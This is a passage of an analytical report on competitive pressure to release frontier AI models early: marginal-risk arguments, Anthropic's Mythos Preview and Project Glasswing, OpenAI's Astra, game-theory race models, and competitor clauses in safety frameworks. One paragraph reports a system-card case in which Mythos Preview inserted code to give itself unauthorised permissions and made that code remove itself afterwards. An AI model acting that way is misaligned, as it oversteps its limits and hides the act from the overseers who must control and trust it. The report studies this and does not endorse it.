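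The example also treats the rival's release date as fixed, although one company's release may cause another to hurry. Suppose two developers have equally unfinished models that are perfect substitutes, and each expects the other to release today. Each calculates that its own release adds no harm, so both release. The expected harm over six weeks is 12 units, but it would have been zero if both had waited.

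Real defects don't always do steady damage that stops when somebody finds them. A single bad event might account for almost all the harm. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can't fix the copies, so with no rival the same defect would do 2 × 52 = 104 units of harm in a year instead of 12. But reviews miss some defects that customers would have found in days, which is a reason to release to at least a few customers.

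### Better a careful developer in front

People who make this argument assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that the world will be safer if the first to build it is careful. They conclude that a careful developer should avoid long delays so that it stays ahead of careless companies and authoritarian governments. Amodei makes a version of this argument in his September essay, writing that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic similarly says in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

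The case for early release is strongest where military power is at stake. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If that is even roughly right, losing the lead could be an irreversible mistake.

But Amodei doesn't conclude that companies should skip their reviews. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He then proposed using export controls to build a lead and spending part of it on safety, perhaps six months out of two years. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to be able to block a release if independent testing shows unacceptable risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

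The American lead also depends less on release dates than on other factors, such as access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, called access to these chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, America gains a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip exports and cloud access, acting against distillation and promoting American AI infrastructure abroad. Since rivals learn from released models, an early release may even shrink the lead it is meant to protect.

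Some critics think fear of China has become an excuse. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of using the pretence of an arms race to weaken safety thresholds, which the developers have been setting themselves because governments and the public have not agreed on any. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American concern about AI misuse in general, in 2021 and 2022, turned into concern that China might gain "unspecified advantages" by building general AI first. The commentator thezvi objects that a company racing to stay ahead induces others to race too, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

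Some people make the same argument about companies, where it comes closer to supporting an early release. Suppose the rival's model in the calculation above causes 4 units of expected harm a week, twice as much as the careful developer's unfinished model. If the careful developer releases early and wins over all the customers who would have used the rival's model, it adds 4 units of harm in the first two weeks and prevents a net 8 in the next four, leaving the public better off by 4 units. But the public would be better off by 8 if the careful developer waited until week 2 and released on the same day as the rival.

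This argument works only if the developer is more careful than its rivals, and a developer that cuts its review short has given up some of that care. For governments, the argument supports continuing to develop models and letting the country's own security agencies use them. For companies, it supports being ready to follow a careless rival quickly, at least if customers don't stay with whichever model they tried first.

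### Influence requires a place at the frontier

Governments and other companies listen to those who build the best models, so a company that falls behind leaves the rules to people who may care less about safety. Some conclude from this that a safety-minded developer must keep releasing frontier models at about the pace of its competitors. Anthropic's paper on 2028 applies the argument to countries, saying that democracies which lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Amodei applies it to companies. He wants a race to the top, in which competition raises safety standards, and says it works better if the most careful company is in the lead because that company can do more to raise the others' standards.

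Amodei's best evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many of them chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. As thezvi points out, applicants may also praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give competitors a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

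Even if the story is accurate, the recruits in it were attracted by how Anthropic behaves, and an early release would hardly improve that. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that his race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. To thezvi, this means Anthropic could pursue it from second place. Among American companies, second place may mean being only a few weeks behind.

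Anthropic's influence in 2026 also came partly from a model it had not put on general sale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic evidence that AI's risks had become undeniable, and says policymakers were unusually open to action. Anthropic had announced what the model could do, given it to selected organisations and published its test results. Governments could learn from all of this without a general release.

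Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He offers this as proof that the strategy works, but it also suggests that a company can lose some of its lead and keep its influence. According to thezvi, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The argument gives a developer good reason to keep building models near the frontier and to show officials what they can do, but much less reason to sell them before the tests are complete. Doing so would show competitors that even a careful company lowers its safety standards under pressure.

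### Defenders need the capability before attackers get it

Models that can find flaws in software will soon be available to criminals and hostile states, whatever any one developer does. The people who maintain the software can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first, so each week a developer spends reviewing a model leaves them a week less to do so. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to remain concentrated and argues for giving defensive tools to trusted people across society. Anthropic also expected such abilities to spread before long, according to its announcement of Mythos Preview, quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026).

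The argument depends on defenders getting the model first. A public release gives it to both sides on the same day, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned that attackers would gain "disproportionate benefit" from such AI because companies' patching and response processes were not designed for it. If a head start for defenders is valuable, a public release gives it up. The argument therefore supports a restricted release, which Anthropic and OpenAI each tried in 2026.

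#### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that run or maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

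Within weeks, the partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found about 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla patched 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as in a comparable scan with an older Claude model, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Another flaw, in a cryptography library on billions of devices, would have let attackers create convincing fake banking sites. The library's maintainers have since patched it.

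Repairs went much more slowly in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Volunteers often run these projects, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, with 217 (about 0.6%) marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

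The ledger probably undercounts the repairs. VulnCheck, a security company that sells information about software flaws and is openly sceptical of Glasswing, has itself found 442 entries in the public catalogue of such flaws that it can trace to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Mozilla alone patched more flaws than the ledger lists as fixed. The ledger's first total, 23,019, was also the number of issues Anthropic had found in open-source projects, so the ledger seems to leave out most of what partners repaired in their own products.

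Many of the findings are also doubtful. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, he had reviewed 34 of them, rejecting 19 as not security flaws and rating six as minor. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. It had said in October that it didn't have enough people to check them all, and it had begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

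Attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because the head start worked and defenders fixed the important flaws in time.

The head start was short compared with the time repairs take. By convention, researchers who find a flaw keep it private for up to 90 days so the owner can fix it, as Anthropic explained in its first update on Glasswing. For a flaw found on 7 April, that period would have ended in early July. In late May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic released the related Claude Fable 5 in June, so the safeguards added in those few weeks had to protect everyone who hadn't finished their repairs.

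Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget that a published patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for exploiting the flaw on any machine without the patch. Finding flaws faster therefore increases the risk to organisations that are slow to update, at least for a while. But better models can also speed up repairs. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before they release it.

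#### Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but at first kept its most advanced hacking functions for a few testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would. The public version refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would also interfere with some legitimate security work.

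Astra shows that a company can give defenders access separately from the general launch, so defenders' needs are no reason to hurry the public version and may even be a reason to delay it. While testing Astra, OpenAI also found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome and began reporting them to the maintainers. A developer can therefore help defenders without giving the model to anyone outside the company.

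#### What a restricted release can skip

Restricted access lets a developer postpone some parts of its review more safely than others. Vetted defenders need many of a model's refusals and classifiers switched off to do their work, so a developer can give them access while it is still tuning these safeguards, as long as it checks who they are and what they do. OpenAI, for example, says its scheme for trusted users still forbids stealing data and writing malware.

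Tests of a model's conduct can't wait until after release, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is as dangerous in a defender's network as anywhere else. IT Brew reports that Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described an early case in which the model inserted code to give itself permissions it didn't have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. A developer would want to understand such behaviour before giving the model access to a bank's systems.

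Restricting access also has drawbacks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that it leaves a private company with the means to break into a large share of the world's software, and gives thieves more reason to steal the model. The company also decides who gets protected first. Anthropic started with large technology companies and a few dozen others, although smaller organisations often take longer to fix their software.

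The case for a head start also doesn't apply to every danger. A software company can send the same patch to millions of machines in a day, but there is no comparable way to protect people from a new disease. Amodei expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A developer could give vaccine researchers early access to a model that is dangerous in biology, but the researchers would need far longer than a few weeks to turn that access into protection.

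### A company that falls behind cannot pay for safety work

One argument is that releasing early is better for safety in the long run because it helps fund safety research. That research needs staff, computing power and access to strong models, which all cost money that comes from customers and investors. Customers and investors prefer the company with the best model on sale, so a company that waits for its review to end while its rivals sell will lose them and have less to spend on the next review.

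Companies seldom say openly that strict safeguards might put them at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues found no such statement in the safety policies they examined, although they suspect that companies worry about it. Amodei comes fairly close when he writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially". He also argues that safety researchers need the newest models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to behave in the ways that worry him, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and a company needs money to keep building such models.

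This is a good reason for a developer to stay in business, but a six-week delay rarely threatens that. The company keeps selling its previous model while it waits, and loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought. It would have spent most of that income on things other than safety, including the next model, which will also need a review. The argument is more convincing for a small developer whose next round of funding depends on a launch. Even then, it explains why the company wants to release early but doesn't show that the public should accept the risk.

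A restricted release can also bring in money. Anthropic set prices for Glasswing participants of $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it writes, but it probably earned little at first because of the $100 million in free use. OpenAI regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for high safety standards may find it easier to win customers, partners and staff, and may suffer less damage to its reputation if something goes wrong.

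How much a delay hurts a company depends on how easily customers switch between models. If they switch easily, a company that releases six weeks late can win most of them back with a better model, but if they tend to stay with a rival, the delay could hurt it for years. The argument from marginal risk, however, depends on people switching easily, because otherwise those denied one model wouldn't do the same harm with a rival's. Both arguments could be true at once, since attackers may switch more quickly than big companies with long contracts. A developer that uses both to justify the same early release should still explain why it expects its customers to switch less readily than attackers.

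## What game models of a race predict

Two developers may each cut a review short because each expects the other to release first, even if both would be better off waiting. Researchers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They specify what each developer can do and what it would gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. These models can show what makes a race more dangerous, provided developers want roughly what the model assumes, but they can't predict what a particular company will do.

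### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.

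The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of a disaster that hits everybody. The losing teams' precautions do not change these odds.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds a rival's safe victory. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

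Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability the lead, and let the leader choose a safety level S. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below S − lead. It then wins, and the value it can expect is its own chance of success, S − lead. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect the leader's chance of success times the value it puts on that success, which is S × (1 − enmity). The follower is indifferent when the two are equal:

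S − lead = S × (1 − enmity), so S = lead ÷ enmity.

The leader sets its safety level at lead ÷ enmity, or at complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it took more precautions, the follower would gain by cutting its own and winning. If it took fewer, it would add risk without benefit, because the follower would already have nothing to gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

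| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the first row, the follower would have to cut its safety level to 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the follower, half of the leader's safety level of 0.4. If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still win, and the outcome's value would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. But the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which it prefers to 0.5, so complete safety on both sides wouldn't last without some agreement.

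The formula measures the lead relative to the time that all possible precautions would take, so a lead of 0.2 means that the follower could catch up by giving up a fifth of them. If dropping every precaution would save ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months. If all the precautions together take only one month, a two-month lead counts as 2, and the formula gives complete safety at any level of enmity, because a follower that skipped everything would still come second. In this model, then, a developer that is two months ahead has no reason to cut a one-month review. A developer that is one month ahead and faces a three-month review may have a reason to cut it if its enmity is above a third.

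### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. The table below applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that skill can matter more than cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
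|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the chance of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would gain it much. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so a reckless winner requires every team to be weak at once. When every team knows all the capabilities, the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

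If skill matters little and enmity is low, disaster can be less likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster in the first case and 78% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements, which the formulas leave out.

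More teams usually mean more danger. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row of the table. The risk can fall, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

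### When luck can decide the race

In the Oxford model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, a better score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, it wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, their results approach the lead ÷ enmity formula.

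Races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it takes more care. The degree to which small leads decide a race, called its decisiveness, also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with enmity set at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

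They illustrate the effect of secrecy with the supposed missile gap of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but kept the real numbers secret, so the Americans built faster and had over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. The example fits the idea that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race, but the model is about states taking fewer precautions with a technology, not building more of it.

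The same researchers also warn that hype about fast and certain progress may add to the danger by making small leads look decisive. Their example was the excitement in 2023 about human-level AI arriving soon. That excitement looks less like hype three years later, but the warning doesn't depend on the example, because a developer that overestimates how much it would lose by coming second will cut its review by more than the real stakes justify.

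In another version of the model, safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. The more the loser's precautions matter, the less safe the race becomes. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is tempted to leave precautions to the other. The loser is also likely to be the less capable state, which tends to have taken fewer precautions.

### When safer technology leads to more danger

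*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which better safety technology sometimes increases the risk of disaster. Two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, unless its rival wins first.

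In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the strongest version has a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything until the follower catches up, and then both deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is between about 17% and 20%, they deploy the strongest version once the follower catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version.

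Suppose researchers find a way to cut the risk of the strongest version from 22% to 16% and share it with both states. Each deployment of that version is now safer, but both states start deploying it immediately. In the example, the overall chance of disaster rises from at most 10% to at least 16%. Economists call this risk compensation, as when people drive faster because their car has better brakes. Once the risk is so low that both states would deploy their strongest version anyway, each further improvement reduces the danger.

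The effect of sharing safety research also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, so shared research is more likely to help. States on better terms have held back from deploying those versions, and a partial improvement in safety may tempt them to go ahead. AI companies face a comparable risk when a safeguard is good enough to persuade managers to release a model but not good enough to make the release safe. Testing whether the safeguard works well enough is a more sensible response than withholding safety research, which would leave everyone with worse safeguards.

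Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the Oxford model about close races. Under the Oxford model's lead ÷ enmity formula, a smaller lead always means less safety, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the follower's older technology has a decent chance of winning. Such a follower gambles on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the follower is too far behind to have a chance, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, which makes the gap safer than a tie.

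Models differ on whether the leader should help a rival catch up. *The IAEA Solution* presents a related model in which the leader shares other discoveries with a follower that agrees to stay out of the dangerous race. When the prize is large, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a regulator should force teams to be careful. In each round of their race, safe teams give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams give up nothing and move faster. Unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and a regulator may catch them. A team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its opponent's last move. The researchers simulate which of these strategies spreads when teams tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

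If the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the income along the way, the result depends on the risk of a setback. For example, if unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development earns the teams more as a group as long as they keep the prize more than two-thirds of the time, which means a risk below one-third.

An individual team has a stronger reason to be unsafe. An unsafe team takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half on average against another unsafe team, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe team gets half a prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. Being unsafe therefore earns three times as much, before accounting for speed and risk. In the simulations, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above about 78%.

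When the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, every team would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway, so regulation helps. Above 78%, fear of a setback already keeps teams careful, so Han and colleagues expect regulation to have no effect. Below 33%, they say it may do harm by delaying the benefits of AI. In a long race, teams depend on income earned along the way. Safe teams tend to do better in such a race when the risk is moderate, though the researchers find some conditions in which more risk-taking would still be better.

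The percentages are hard to apply to AI because the model counts only harm to the racing teams. An unsafe team that suffers a setback loses its gains, and in another version the racing teams share the damage. The researchers measure social welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out the public. If a failed release would also hurt people outside the race, regulation could be worthwhile at a risk far below 33%. The model still explains why rules that apply to everyone may be necessary even if every developer would prefer a careful industry.

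### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

The Oxford model supports the intuition that developers will slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Suppose a team values winning at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Compared with winning, losing the race is half as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4. If the team instead values a disaster at −100, losing is only a quarter as bad as a disaster, so enmity falls to 0.25 and the safety level rises to 0.8.

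Game models from 2025 and 2026 reach conflicting conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers of general AI who each decide when to deploy, with the first to deploy taking everything. Safety testing delays deployment. A catastrophe would harm both developers no matter who caused it, so each expects the same loss from one whether it goes first or lets its rival go first. That loss therefore doesn't affect the choice, and in the model even the prospect of a huge catastrophe doesn't slow the race.

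This is the marginal-risk argument in mathematical form, and it depends on the same condition. The developer can leave the harm from a catastrophe out of its decision only if the rival's system would be about as likely to cause one. A developer that could make its own system safer by waiting, or that doubts the rival will deploy, still has a reason to wait.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose a speed between zero and full racing. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms are equally capable and not too far beyond what safety research can handle, pausing together can be an equilibrium. If they are further beyond it, they race. Pausing is easier to sustain if the danger is greater, safety research moves faster, or the firms care more about future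 profits. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can, an equilibrium in which both race remains possible. The firms could therefore race because each expects the other to, even when a safe outcome is achievable.

In the basic model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger ends when firms stop racing, so greater danger shortens the race. In another version, existing systems remain dangerous after firms stop. A high but constant danger then can't stop the race, because firms face it whether they race or not. It even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect. Here, only danger that grows with each step makes firms stop.

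A hosted AI model resembles the basic version of the game because its developer can switch it off, while published weights, which can't be recalled, resemble the other version. Each time a developer publishes a dangerous model, the others can prevent less harm by holding back their own, at least for the kinds of harm that the published model already makes possible.

The incentive to race also depends on how much a country or company gains by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a moratorium and a race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. Racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, which is worth 0. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If both countries hold back and each has an even chance of coming first, each can expect 1 minus half the advantage. A country certain to win by racing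 could expect 0.85, so it would gain by racing only if the winner's advantage was above 0.3. Claims that the winner takes everything therefore imply that restraint is irrational.

### A race between real people

All these results come from mathematics or simulation. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of Han's race on people. They recruited 471 people online and based the main analysis on the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

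Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned a higher immediate payment. After the first five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split them. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

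The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those with 60%. A separate test of each player's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, did choose unsafe development more often than the other two. (One caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the statistics and the discussion agree.)

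The design may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race against a player who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize and, even in the 90% group, carries only a 10% risk of a setback. A player who makes that choice can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying. Almost any player who cared about points had a reason to take a small risk, whatever the maximum risk.

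The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main analyses, and about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered. This doesn't prove that one unsafe move caused the next, because the researchers found the effect while exploring the data and each player's choices also affected the opponent's.

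The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often. In the full analysis, however, this applied when both players had been safe in the previous round, and it was significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe while their opponent was safe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead taking more risks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless.

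The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because no one played without a rival. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a dangerous AI release may hurt many others. Of the players, 44% came from South Africa, and none was deciding for a real company with lawyers, customers and a safety team.

### Where the models fit AI releases badly

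In the Oxford model, the race ends when one team wins. AI companies have overtaken one another repeatedly, often within weeks, and several sell their models at the same time. Coming second there is less harmful than permanently losing a race, which should mean lower enmity and more safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) is closer to this market because its teams share the income from intermediate products in proportion to their speed. But a market with several sellers also has several possible sources of accidents, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too.

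The models also mostly treat building a system and deploying it as one step. They leave out developers that delay a release while they keep improving their systems, or that give a system only to vetted customers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets states deploy a weaker version of the technology, which is similar to a partial release but limits what the technology can do rather than who can use it. By leaving out these options, the models overstate what a developer must give up to finish its review.

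The models also leave out reputation. In most of them, a disaster ends the game and smaller incidents carry no penalty. Han's regulator imposes a mild one, taking one round's income from a team it catches. A real company that releases a faulty model may lose customers and staff or attract new laws, and its rivals may gain from its mistake. This gives it a reason to be careful even if it expects to win, but only about faults that outsiders would notice and trace to the company.

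Finally, the models assume that every precaution slows development, but some don't. Customers want a coding agent that stays within its instructions, so training it to do so improves the product. Suppose the first half of all possible precautions in the Oxford model caused no delay. A leader with a lead of 0.2 could then choose a safety level of 0.7 and still win, even if the follower dropped every precaution that slowed it down. At enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 30%. The other half would still take time, as safeguard checks and outside tests do in a real review.

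## Clauses that let safety rules bend when a rival moves first

The game models assume that a developer chooses its precautions anew in each race. Real developers write many of theirs down in advance, in safety policies that set out which safeguards each ability requires. A competitor clause is a provision in such a policy that lets the company relax its requirements because a rival has moved first or may do so. It turns the marginal-risk argument into a standing rule. The clause's wording determines whether a forecast about a rival is enough to invoke it and how far the company can then relax its requirements.

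### OpenAI's clause

The most detailed competitor clause is in the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it may lower the safeguards it requires, but only in that capability area. For example, a rival's biology model without comparable safeguards would not allow OpenAI to weaken its protections against hacking.

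OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim. The framework's stated reason for this last condition is to avoid a race to the bottom.

The scenario must already have occurred, so OpenAI can't use the clause merely because it expects a rival to match its model in six weeks. But the framework also counts a rival that has developed a high-risk system without releasing it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that announced the new version, mentions only a developer that "releases a high-risk system". OpenAI would find it hard to confirm what safeguards surround a model that is still inside another company, and the clause doesn't explain how it would check. The clause also doesn't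 require an outside body to agree, or set a deadline for the announcement or a date for restoring the stricter rules.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without its recommendation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. The people who feel rival pressure most directly therefore decide whether the clause applies, unless the board intervenes.

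Rivals can also affect a release without the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the framework requires it to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies already offer and the public evidence of how well they are protected. This step sets no minimum for safeguards and requires no separate announcement. OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards partly because a rival's model was on sale, without ever mentioning the clause. A careful reader might notice, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

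Rivals' actions cannot change the capability thresholds themselves. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, even if it adds nothing to what competitors already sell. Anthropic similarly compares one of its biological thresholds with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines prevent every new model from looking like a small step beyond the last.

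*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It questions where the framework sets its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against a misbehaving model. If the ordinary rules leave this much to judgement, a company under pressure may have little need for an exception.

The rule for Critical models has the same weakness. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 text did not define that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When Astra approached that level in August 2026, OpenAI paused some training, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework's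 commitment to do so. But on 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 framework, before it had updated the text. Because OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, it can resume development without citing a rival.

OpenAI has been rewriting these rules since August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a framework that covers training as well as deployment. It described tighter controls but did not mention the competitor clause. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company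 was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. The 2025 clause remains in force until a new text replaces it.

### Anthropic's change from version 2 to version 3

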